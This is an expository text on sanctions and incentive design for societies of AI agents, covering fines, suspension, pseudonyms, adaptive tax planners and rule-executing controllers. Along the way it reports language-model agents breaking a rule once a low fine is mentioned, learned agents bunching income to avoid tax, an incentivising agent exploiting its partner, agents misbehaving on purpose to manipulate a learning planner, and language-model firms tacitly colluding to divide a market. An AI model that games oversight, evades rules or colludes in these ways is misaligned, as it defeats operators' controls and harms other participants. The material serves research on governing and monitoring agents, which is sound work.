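An agent cannot lose more than it has. Economists call this *limited liability*. Suppose an agent has a balance of 30 and the monitor checks 20 per cent of actions. The required penalty is 58.8, but the agent can pay at most 30. Violating therefore adds an expected penalty of only about 5, half of what the agent gains. The operator could check 40 per cent of actions instead, which would make a penalty of 30 sufficient. It could also require a deposit of at least 58.8 before an agent enters, but that shuts out honest owners who cannot raise the money. Without a deposit, owners can keep their agents' balances low by withdrawing profits.

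Suspension can work on an agent with no money, because it takes away future income. If the agent earns 2 per round, a suspension must last 30 rounds to cost it at least as much as a fine of 58.8. The suspension costs less if the agent can work elsewhere, and nothing if its owner was about to retire it. Removing an agent can still protect others even when it deters nobody. This effect is called incapacitation, and *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of enforcement, lists it among the standard extensions of the theory.

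Their list also includes *marginal deterrence*, which means leaving offenders a reason to stop at a smaller offence. Suppose a monitor catches 20 per cent of violations with no false alarms, and the largest possible penalty is 100. An agent would gain 24 by copying a few forbidden records and 28 by copying the whole database.

| Penalty for a few records | Penalty for the whole database | Net gain from a few records | Net gain from the whole database |
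|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 8 |
| 60 | 100 | 12 | 8 |

When both offences carry the maximum penalty, the agent copies everything. Reducing the penalty for the smaller offence makes stopping after a few records the better option for the agent. However, the maximum penalty deterred agents who would gain between 12 and 20 from copying a few records, and the reduced penalty gives them a reason to do so. Whether to reduce it depends on how much worse the larger offence is. Giving offenders a reason to stop is one argument for the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in long-lived commons.

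### Exclusion as the only sanction

A fine mostly moves money from one party to another, so Becker put its cost to society at about zero, apart from the cost of collecting it. Exclusion, by contrast, deprives the group of any useful work the agent would have done. This loss is the central problem in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, by Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues. They simulated 90 agents fighting through 60 levels of increasingly strong enemies. The group's rules could require agents to fight or defend, but hiding was safer for the individual. The only sanction was exclusion from the shared weapons, shields and potions, which made offenders less useful in later battles.

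With no exclusion, shirkers took equipment and wasted it. With fixed exclusions of seven levels or more, too few agents had equipment, and the group did about as badly as with no exclusion. The best fixed length was four levels, if new leaders upheld the exclusions their predecessors had imposed. Graduated exclusions, which grew by one level with each repeat offence, did about as well as the best fixed length, and performance stayed about the same when the maximum exclusion rose to ten levels.

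Graduation therefore helped because the designers did not need to find the right exclusion length in advance. Blackledge and colleagues attribute the result mainly to offenders being able to re-equip between short exclusions. They mention a stronger incentive to participate only as a possibility, so the experiment is better evidence about the losses exclusion causes than about deterrence.

### New names for punished agents

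An owner whose agent has a bad record can register the same software under a new name. Suppose a new name costs 5 and a newcomer earns 20 less in total than an established agent before others trust it. The owner can then escape any penalty for 25, so a fine of 58.8 is no more effective than a fine of 25. Excluding the agent from the market also costs the owner at most 25.

Friedman and Resnick analyse this problem for people on the internet in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Considerable cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with good reputations. Anyone who abandons a name then faces that treatment again. Honest newcomers face it too, which is the social cost in the title. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium sustains much more cooperation than this one in a large population where players meet at random, have finite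 lives, can change identities and sometimes make mistakes.

*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides, covers two remedies: charging for identifiers and committing players to the ones they have. In the example above, a fee of 38.8 on top of the 20 in lost earnings would make a new name cost as much as the fine. A refundable deposit burdens honest owners less than a fee, because they get it back when they leave in good standing. It also ensures there is money to pay the fine.

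A persistent identity ties every agent to an owner who cannot discard the record. The identity has to follow the owner because the owner can run a different model under the same name, or the same model under a different name. Moore (2018) distinguishes an identity's durability (how hard it is to acquire or change) from its connectedness (how it links different settings). A durable identity can be a pseudonym that doesn't reveal the owner, as long as it stays the same within one setting. Tomašev and colleagues propose verifiable credentials, digital attestations that others can check, as part of the infrastructure for trust among agents.

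Persistent identities also have drawbacks. A false alarm stays on an honest owner's record, so operators need a way to correct records or let old offences expire. Linking records across markets makes it harder to escape a penalty but reveals more about what the owner does. An owner can still sell a name with a good record, and a thief can misuse one. Someone also has to issue the identities, and that issuer could shut an owner out of the market by refusing to provide one.

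### Paying for compliance

A reward for passing a check creates the same incentive as a fine of equal size for failing it. If breaking a rule gains an agent 10, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of violations and 5 per cent of compliant actions, a reward or fine of 11.8 is enough to deter it. Over 100 compliant actions, the monitor wrongly flags about 5, so fines cost the agents about 59 in total, whereas rewards for the other 95 cost the operator about 1,118. Unlike fines, rewards work on agents that have nothing to lose, and they give owners a reason to keep an identity in good standing. But they can attract agents that join only to collect them.

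Language-model agents seem to prefer rewarding to punishing. In the public goods game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the models used between 0 and 0.88 punishments for every reward, whereas human players in an earlier experiment used 1.66. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, still contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the humans' 18.3. High contributions can therefore occur alongside rewards, but the rewards may not have caused them.

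The option to punish may not raise contributions among language-model agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), it raised final contributions by about 12 tokens among humans but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among agents, depending on model size. Final contributions also fell in four of the nine models that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) could compare. Players in these experiments punish each other and may choose the wrong targets, so the results do not show how agents would respond to an accurate central monitor.

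### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can make violations more common. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then under three dollars, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The centres removed the fine at the start of week 17.

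| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine was low compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned. That could explain why it failed to reduce lateness, but not why lateness doubled. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations, which they could not distinguish with their data. Parents may have feared some unspecified consequence until the fine showed them that nothing worse would happen. Or the fine may have turned a favour from the teachers, which parents felt they should not abuse, into a service they could buy.

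*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) found the same increase in another ten centres. Lateness rose most among families that had often been late before the fine. Other evidence shows that the effect is not universal. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues), survey respondents who read about a similar fine expected to be late less often, though people may not act as they expect to.

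In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report that after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced fines for parents who collected their children late, late collections fell from about 159 to 96 a month. The town had also consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude children as a last resort. Because the town combined these measures, we can't tell which of them reduced lateness.

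Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, looked for a similar effect in twelve language models, ten of them open-weight. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and was told to keep costs down. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier, and the cheapest one charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified supplier. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten models complied in every trial. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 per cent in Gemma 4 31B. It fell by less in five other models and did not change in the remaining five.

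An agent that only compared costs would have broken the rule when the prompt mentioned no fine. The models therefore had some tendency to obey without a fine, and a weak penalty reduced that tendency in several of them. This complicates the approach of Pierucci and colleagues, who rely entirely on formal sanctions because AI systems may lack anything like the moral commitments that help people follow rules. However, the sentence added to the prompt mentioned both a fine and a low chance of an audit, so it is unclear which of them reduced compliance.

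A large fine did not always restore compliance either. In another version, the prompt described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine but also stated that using a certified supplier was not mandatory. The expected fine was well above the extra cost of a certified supplier, yet Gemini 3 Flash chose one in only 18 per cent of trials. Four other models chose one every time.

The lasting effect of the day-care fine may not carry over to AI agents. The parents remembered the fine after it ended, and their behaviour did not return to what it had been. If an operator deletes a fine from the prompt of an agent without long-term memory, nothing in the agent's context would show that the fine had existed. An agent that keeps notes, or whose developer trained it while the fine was in force, could still behave as if lateness had a price.

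## Planners that adjust rewards as agents learn

Whoever sets a fixed penalty has to know in advance how much agents gain from breaking a rule. A planner can instead start with a guess and correct it as it observes what agents do. This helps when the gains change over time or nobody can measure them. However, the agents are also learning from the planner's incentives, so each side has to adapt to the other as it changes.

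### Taxing the harm done to others

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic answer to how large an incentive should be. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) defines a *Pigouvian tax* as a charge per unit of an activity equal to the harm that one more unit does to others. An agent that pays the tax has a selfish reason to take that harm into account.

The prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma for two agents, makes the calculation simple. Both agents earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. With a tax of t on defection, an agent's payoffs are:

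| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 − t | 1 − t |

Without a tax, an agent always earns 1 more by defecting. Its defection also lowers the other agent's payoff by 3, either from 3 to 0 or from 4 to 1. The Pigouvian tax is therefore 3. A smaller tax would also work in this game, because any tax above 1 makes cooperation *dominant*, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other agent does.

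The size of the tax matters more when agents choose how much of something to do. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax that underestimates the harm leaves part of it unpriced. Even so, a rough tax can remove much of the welfare loss. *The AI Layoff Trap* models firms that automate jobs and thereby reduce the incomes their own customers spend. In that model, the welfare loss grows with the square of the gap between private and social incentives, so a tax that closes half the gap removes three quarters of the loss.

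A learning agent can respond to such incentives without understanding their purpose. In a simulation from *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), an agent crossed a line of cells and earned rewards only for arriving quickly. It could move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that cleaned up pollution but lowered its reward. With a simple subsidy, the agent learned to take the detour more often early in each run, and less pollution built up.

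### The two-level problem

A planner that doesn't know the right tax can try to learn it. This creates a *two-level problem*, in which the agents optimise their own rewards at the lower level and the planner optimises the incentives at the upper level. Let θᵢ stand for the adjustable parameters of agent i, φ for those of the planner, Vᵢ for the agent's own expected reward and Iᵢ for the incentive it expects to receive, which is negative for a tax. Each agent maximises

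Vᵢ(θ) + Iᵢ(θ, φ)

and the planner maximises

W(θ) − α × (size of the incentives)

where W is the sum of the agents' own rewards, and α sets how much the planner minds paying out or collecting money.

The difficulty is that φ does not appear in W. A tax changes the agents' own rewards only by changing how they behave, and that happens after they have learned. A planner that checks how today's welfare depends on today's tax finds no connection at all. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, solved this by having the planner look one learning step ahead. If agents learn by gradient ascent, which means taking small steps in whatever direction raises their total reward, agent i changes its parameters by

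Δθᵢ = ηᵢ × ∂(Vᵢ + Iᵢ)/∂θᵢ

where ηᵢ is its learning rate. The planner then maximises welfare after this step, W(θ + Δθ), instead of current welfare. Leaving out the cost term, its gradient is approximately

Σᵢ ηᵢ × (∂²Iᵢ/∂φ∂θᵢ) × (∂W/∂θᵢ)

The factor ∂²Iᵢ/∂φ∂θᵢ measures how much a change in the incentive alters the agent's learning, and ∂W/∂θᵢ measures how much the resulting change in the agent's behaviour benefits the group.

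In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if the two agents cooperate with probabilities x₁ and x₂, agent 1 expects to earn 1 + 3x₂ − x₁ and to pay a tax of t × (1 − x₁). Its payoff after tax rises by t − 1 for each unit increase in x₁, so its next learning step changes x₁ by η × (t − 1). Total welfare is 2 + 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the two agents' steps together change it by 4η × (t − 1). Each extra unit of tax therefore adds 4η to welfare after the next step, so the planner raises the tax. Once the tax passes 1, the agents start learning to cooperate.

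### Early planners and agents that pay each other

The experiments of 2018 to 2021 used small learning programs in simple games and are now mainly of historical interest, but later systems still use their formulation. Baumann and colleagues tested their planner on pairs of agents that initially cooperated a quarter of the time. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma; Chicken, where an agent is tempted to exploit a cooperator; and Stag Hunt, where the only reason to defect is fear that the other agent will. The researchers switched the planner off after 4,000 rounds and let the agents play another 4,000 without it.

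| Chance that both agents cooperate | Never had a planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted only in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even without incentives. In the other games, the planner had changed the agents' behavior without changing what was in their interest. The amounts it handed out did fall toward zero, because it first rewarded cooperation when that was rare, then switched to punishing defection once that had become rare.

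These results depended on the planner having exact information about the agents' expected rewards. When it had to estimate the gradients from observed play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3 per cent, and the average incentive per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31.

Agents can also learn to reward one another without a central planner. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this called LIO. Each LIO agent has an ordinary policy for acting and a separate function that sets how much it rewards the others. After the recipients have learned from these rewards, the agent that gave them adjusts this function to increase its own reward from the environment, minus what it gave. It faces the same two-level problem as a planner but optimizes only its own return.

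One test was a game called Escape Room. An agent earns a reward of 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1. The best possible total for two agents is 9. LIO agents came close to it, as one learned to reward the other for pulling the lever. Ordinary learners ended with a negative total. Adding an action that let ordinary learners reward each other helped only in some runs, because the giver benefits many learning updates later, when the recipient's behaviour has changed.

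In Cleanup, a harder game in which apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, one LIO agent learned to clean while the other picked the apples and rewarded it. Their total reward approached that of a single learner controlling both agents. However, *D3C* (2020) reports that plain learners also did well in this version of Cleanup, so the game may be a weak test of LIO's advantage. *D3C* also objects that LIO agents need access to each other's policies and rewards. Yang and colleagues built a version that estimates the other agents' policies from their actions, but it still needed the others' observations and rewards, and it solved Escape Room more slowly.

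Self-interested agents can also exploit those they reward. When the researchers paired one LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and itself defected. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) describes how an agent can stop giving rewards once its partner has settled into cooperating, leaving the partner worse off than if it had never accepted them. Chelărescu let agents refuse rewards. This prevented exploitation, but the agents usually failed to cooperate.

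### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) scaled the two-level problem up to a small simulated economy. Four or ten agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. Those who earned more per house learned to specialise in building, and the others sold them materials. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner set income tax rates for several brackets, and the system shared the revenue equally among the agents.

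Training the agents and the planner at once was unstable because every change in tax rates changed what the agents should do. Before the planner began to optimise, the researchers therefore introduced labour costs and taxes gradually and exposed the agents to highly random tax rates. The agents learned to respond to many different tax schedules, so the planner's experiments were less disruptive.

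The main baseline was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which computes optimal tax rates from the distribution of income and its *elasticity*, a measure of how strongly people's earnings respond to tax rates. In a one-step economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner learned almost the same schedule as Saez's. In the larger economy, it did better:

| Improvement over the Saez tax | Four agents | Ten agents |
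|---|---|---|
| Welfare, giving more weight to low earners | over 8% | over 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

The Saez formula did worse there because it assumes that one agent's response to a tax does not affect the others. In the simulation, a higher tax on top earners led the best builder to buy fewer materials, which lowered the incomes of the poorest agents. The researchers made the comparison fair by trying many values for the elasticity in the Saez formula and keeping the one that worked best.

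The agents also learned to avoid tax. High earners bunched their income into some years and earned little in others, so more of it fell into brackets with low rates. The planner still beat the baselines, but its own schedule had created this opportunity by taxing middle incomes most heavily. The researchers saw no such bunching under a US-style schedule, whose rates rose steadily with income.

### Planners for language-model agents

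The AI Economist needed up to a billion training samples. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead used copies of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as both the planner and the workers, without changing their weights. The planner read a summary of incomes, past tax rates and the welfare those rates had produced, then proposed changing each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points. Each of the 100 workers had a short biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who resents high taxes, and chose how many hours to work.

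With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule produced 93 per cent more simulated welfare than the US federal schedule. A search that made small changes to the planner's schedule raised the gain to 114 per cent. In a simpler version with three brackets, a schedule from Saez's formula also beat the planner. These comparisons support the conclusion that a small language model can find a good schedule by trial and error, though better ones exist. This is more modest than the abstract's claim of improving on Saez's solutions. *TaxAgent* (2025), another tax planner built on a language model, reports greater equality without a substantial loss of productivity.

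Language models can change more than payments. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), the planner adds rules to the players' instructions and adjusts how many rounds of discussion they have and who can talk to whom. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) is about language models that write reward functions for teams of learning agents. It warns of *incentive drift*, in which a generated reward encourages agents to compete over a proxy and undermines the coordination it was meant to support.

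### Delay, overshoot and oscillation

Agents take time to respond, and a planner that ignores the delay can keep raising a tax that is already high enough. Suppose many agents play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and each defects unless the tax is above 1. The planner does not know this threshold. It starts with no tax and aims for a defection rate of 10 per cent. After every round, it changes the tax by half of (defection rate − 0.1), so the tax rises by 0.45 when everyone defects and falls by 0.05 when nobody does. The agents react to the tax from two rounds earlier, perhaps because their owners are slow to update them.

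| Round | Current tax | Tax that agents react to | Defection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.35 | 0.45 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 6 | 2.25 | 1.35 | 0% |
| 7 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 0% |
| … | … | … | … |
| 32 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0% |
| 33 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 34 | 1.35 | 0.95 | 100% |
| 35 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 36 | 2.25 | 1.35 | 0% |

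The tax is high enough in round 4, but the agents are still reacting to earlier, lower taxes, so the planner raises it twice more, which engineers call *overshoot*. Defection then falls below the planner's target, and the planner slowly lowers the tax until defection returns. The cycle repeats every 30 rounds, and everyone defects in three of them. Defection therefore averages the targeted 10 per cent, although in any single round either everyone defects or no one does.

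Without the delay, the tax would eventually swing between 1.00 and 1.45, and defection would return for only one round at a time. Smaller adjustments also reduce the overshoot, but they slow the planner. If it changed the tax by a tenth of the error instead of half, the tax would peak at 1.26, but the agents would not cooperate until round 15. Aiming for zero defection would stop the tax from falling, but if the monitor wrongly flagged 5 per cent of cooperating agents, the tax would rise by 0.025 every round without limit.

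Identical agents are especially hard to steer because they all switch at the same moment. If agents gain different amounts by defecting, the defection rate falls gradually as the tax rises. Let s be how much it falls per unit of tax, and let k be the planner's step size, which is 0.5 in the example. Close to the target, the distance x between the tax and its resting value follows

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k × s × x(t − 2)

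The swings die out if k × s is below about 0.62 and grow if it is higher. Without the delay, the limit would be 2. If the agents' gains are spread evenly over a range of 1, then s is 1 and k × s is 0.5, so the tax settles. If the range is only 0.5, k × s is 1 and the tax keeps swinging. A market full of copies of the same model could easily have this problem, since the copies may respond to a tax in nearly the same way.

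Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots, offers methods for checking a system's stability before it goes into use. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that AI alignment should make more use of it, including for incentives among several agents. One tool he lists, *model predictive control*, uses a model of the system to simulate the effects of an action before choosing it, and repeats this as new measurements arrive. A planner that knew about the two-round delay could stop at 1.35 in round 4 and wait. Engineers use another tool, *robust control*, to look for rules that stay stable even if the model is wrong by a bounded amount. Perrier illustrates his position with a toy model and does not test these methods on agent societies.

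A planner can also wait for the agents to adapt before it acts again. If the planner in the example changed the tax only every third round, the tax would never exceed 1.45, though the agents would start cooperating in round 12 instead of round 6. Karten and colleagues found a similar benefit from waiting. Their planner reached 62 per cent of the best known welfare with tax years of 8 steps, 85 per cent with 64 steps and 90 per cent with 128. Doubling the year again brought no further gain. Their workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax schedule. But the runs with short years were also much shorter in total, which may account for part of the difference.

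*Adaptive control* estimates how a system responds while controlling it. In *Adaptive Incentive Design*, Ratliff and Fiez (2018) applied this idea to a planner that does not know how agents make decisions, and proved that their method converges under certain conditions, even with noisy observations. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) and *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) continue this work. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) proves that if a planner observes only the agents' actions, then in the worst case its losses while learning grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe the agents' payoffs.

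### Agents that misbehave now to get better terms later

Agents that know how a planner learns may behave badly on purpose to change what it learns. Suppose a planner pays agents 1.1 for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and raises an agent's payment by 0.5 whenever that agent defects. Cooperating already leaves the agent 0.1 better off than defecting. But if it defects once, it gives up 0.1 and then collects an extra 0.5 in every later round when it cooperates.

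Much of the theory assumes that agents respond only to the current incentive, without considering future rounds. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) makes this assumption explicitly and describes it as normal in its field. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) dropped it in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*. In their model, a planner estimates one agent's private preferences from noisy observations of its actions. The agent knows the planner's learning rule and can depart from its best immediate action to shift the estimate. Every departure reduces its immediate payoff, and the researchers cap the total amount of manipulation over T rounds at a budget C.

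They proved that the planner's total loss, compared with a planner that knows the agent's preferences, grows at best in proportion to

max(log T, min(C, T))

A planner loses little while learning about an agent that does not manipulate. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 only doubles the loss. If the agent's budget for manipulation grows in proportion to time, the loss becomes 100 times larger, so the planner never improves on average. No learning rule in the broad class studied can avoid this. In one example, a little manipulation helps the planner because it happens to offset a bias in the planner's own learning rule.

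How much manipulation to expect depends on what it costs the agent. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, argue that earlier work made it look too easy by letting agents simply report a false profile. In their model, a regulator pays travellers to choose greener transport and infers from past trips how much each one needs. A committed cyclist who wants a driver's larger subsidy has to keep making trips by car, and the regulator may take a long time to reclassify them. Manipulation cannot pay in round t as long as

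t < 1 + (2 ÷ D) × (c ÷ R)²

Here D measures how much a single choice reveals about the traveller's profile, c is the smallest loss per round from acting out a false profile, and R is the most that better incentives could be worth. If D is 0.02 and c is half of R, manipulation cannot produce a net gain in the first 25 rounds. A regulator is therefore better protected against manipulation when it finds profiles hard to tell apart, but it also gives honest travellers less suitable incentives. In simulations based on travel data from London, travellers did better by behaving honestly than by manipulating the regulator.

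This reassurance may not apply to AI agents. Araldo and colleagues assume that a manipulator keeps to one false profile, and they exclude long-term planning on the grounds that people have limited rationality. A capable AI agent could plan when to fake, for example only when it would lose little by doing so. The guarantee also stops holding after enough rounds, and a software agent might take part in thousands.

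A planner can limit how much any one agent influences it. In *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* (2022), the planner removes agents that fail a test for manipulation, and an agent that passes can gain only a limited amount from manipulation over the whole period. The proof assumes that only one agent behaves strategically, so it would not cover a group of agents that defect together to raise everyone's subsidy.

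### When real agents differ from simulated ones

Experimenting on a live market is expensive, so researchers train planners on simulated agents. The planner's incentives are only as good as the simulation. In the AI Economist's simulated economy, a standard statistical estimate of the elasticity from past taxes and incomes was about 0.87, but Saez's formula worked best with a value of about 3. A planner that used the estimate would have set the wrong rates, even though the data came from the economy it was taxing.

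Agents may also have options that the simulation leaves out, such as moving to another market or hiding income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's advantage depends on agents having no responses beyond the modelled actions. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a paper from the AI Economist project, does not endorse using its simulated policies for real policymaking.

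In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to narrow the gap by learning the simulation from observed behaviour. Their system infers hidden traits, such as skills and preferences, from each agent's history and predicts how agents with those traits will respond to new incentives. The planner trains on these predictions and keeps updating its estimates of the traits during real interactions. It outperformed standard reinforcement-learning planners in tax, teamwork and facility-location tasks. However, the method treats each agent's traits as fixed, so an agent's history could suddenly become misleading if its owner replaces the underlying model.

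### Whose welfare counts, and who pays

A planner needs a definition of collective welfare, and reasonable definitions can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy gives two agents 20 and 100, and another gives them 50 and 60. A planner that maximises the total chooses the first, while one that prioritises the worse-off agent chooses the second. In the AI Economist, the Saez tax baseline always beat the US-style baseline on welfare weighted toward low earners, but the order often reversed when the measure was equality multiplied by productivity.

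Letting the agents vote on the planner does not ensure that it serves all of them. In one run by Karten and colleagues, two of three workers kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility than the other two. A planner's objective can also leave people out altogether. A planner that counts only the profits of the selling agents in a market will treat collusion as a success, because its total excludes the buyers who pay the higher prices. Whoever chooses the objective therefore has considerable power over the society.

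The planner's incentives also have to be funded. Paying two agents 1.1 each to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma costs 2.2 per round and raises their joint earnings, before the payments, from 2 to 6. A flat charge of 1.1 on each agent would cover the cost and still leave both with 3, but only if they cannot avoid the charge by leaving. Baumann and colleagues tested a planner that could move rewards between agents but not add any. Under this restriction, mutual cooperation fell from 98.7 to 91.4 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 99.1 to 69.2 per cent in Stag Hunt, where success varied widely between runs. In Stag Hunt, the planner needs to make mutual cooperation more attractive than mutual defection, which it cannot do by moving rewards between two agents who are behaving the same way.

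Taxes raise money, and how it is used affects whether agents want to stay. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms that pay the ideal automation tax earn as much as they would under full cooperation only if they get the revenue back in equal shares. A refund based on how much each firm paid would cancel the tax's incentive.

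## A controller that executes published rules

A controller that executes published rules is more predictable than a planner, which keeps changing its incentives. With published rules, every agent can look up the consequences of an action before taking it. Researchers built systems of this kind in the early 2000s, and Pierucci and colleagues have adapted them for language-model agents.

### Electronic institutions

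An *electronic institution* is a software environment that determines which messages agents can send each other, in what order and with what effect. *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the idea with an auction house. While a good is on offer, a buyer can only raise a hand, and the house treats any other gesture as a refusal. If the buyer wins, the house hands over the good, charges the buyer and pays the seller. The house does not need to know how anyone decides what to bid. An electronic institution likewise assumes nothing about how agents work internally, so programs from different owners can take part.

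Designers divide the institution into *scenes*, such as a meeting room or an auction. Each scene has a diagram of the states a conversation can be in and the messages that move it from one state to the next. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, describe software that runs these diagrams. AMELI gives every outside agent a *governor*, a program that handles all its messages. When a buyer makes a bid, four things can happen:

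1. The governor forwards the bid to the program that manages the scene.
2. The scene manager checks the bid against the rules and the current state of the auction.
3. If the bid is valid, the scene manager updates the auction and passes the bid to the recipients' governors.
4. If the bid is invalid, the buyer's governor reports that it failed, and the auction does not change.

In one example, a buyer called BIGWire offers 18 euros for zero units, and the scene manager rejects the bid. Governors also track obligations. If a buyer accepts an offer, its governor records a duty to pay and deletes it once the buyer pays. AMELI reads all these rules from a file, so an operator can change them by loading another file, without reprogramming.

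This is mostly regimentation, but agents can also do harm through valid messages. For example, two firms that choose how much to produce can divide the market between them through a long series of individually permissible choices. A filter that checks one message at a time will not stop this. Esteva and colleagues also explain how a governor in AMELI tracks an agent's obligations, but they describe no penalty for an agent that never fulfills them.

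### Rules with an "or else"

The governance graph of Pierucci and colleagues adds penalties. Before the first round, the system publishes a file called the *manifest*, which contains the graph of standings and moves, settings such as the size of each fine, and the procedure for choosing a move. The controller can make only the moves that the manifest lists. The system also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so auditors can confirm which version was in force.

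The designers write each rule in a grammar that the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom published in 1995, with one later addition, the object:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribute (who) | Any firm in the market |
| Deontic (must, may or must not) | Must |
| Aim (do what) | Choose independently |
| Object (concerning what) | Its production quantities |
| Condition (when) | If the monitor detects evidence of collusion |
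| Or else (consequence) | The firm's standing changes from active to warning |

Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and written instructions give an agent everything in this table except the last row, the "or else". Compliance then depends on the agent's dispositions, whereas adding the "or else" makes it a matter of self-interest. In this example, the rule takes effect when the monitor detects evidence of collusion, so a firm can receive a warning for crossing the monitor's thresholds even if it chose its quantities independently.

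A case passes through three programs. The monitor, called the Oracle, looks for four signals in public market data: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model. If it finds enough evidence, it opens a case. The *policy program* combines the case with the firm's current standing and requests a move. The controller then checks that the manifest lists the move, that the firm has the right standing for it, and that any waiting period is over.

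The controller records every move it makes or refuses in a log that allows additions but no edits. Each entry includes the case, the old and new standing and the hash of the manifest. An auditor can therefore trace a fine back to the rule and evidence behind it.

| Standing | Cost to the firm | Route back to active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | – |
| Warning | None | The warning expires |
| Fined | 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and at least $200 | Sustained recovery or a credit |
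| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

A firm earns a credit after two rounds of recovery and can spend it to lower its fine by one level. It gets no relief while market concentration is above a limit, which corresponds to one firm selling about 77 per cent of a product.

No single graph is correct. Pierucci and colleagues estimate that a graph with only active and suspended standings needs about three settings, while one with four standings and routes back to better standing needs at least 18. The smaller graph is easier to check but treats a minor pricing anomaly like systematic manipulation. They recommend the smallest graph that deters violations and lets offenders recover, because each extra standing can create a loophole.

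### The Cournot experiment

In a *Cournot market*, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In 2024, Lin and colleagues studied two language-model firms selling two goods, where each firm could make a different good more cheaply. In all ten runs with this setup, the firms divided the market by specialising in their cheaper goods, although they could not communicate. Pierucci and colleagues used this market to test their governance graph.

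In Lin and colleagues' market, the price of each good was 100 minus half its total output. Each firm's cheaper good cost 40 per unit to make, and its other good cost 50. The table shows three possible outcomes calculated from these figures.

| | Each firm's output of its cheaper and other good | Price of each good | Profit per firm | Collusion tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
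| Complete market division | 60 and 0 | 70.0 | 1,800 | 4 |
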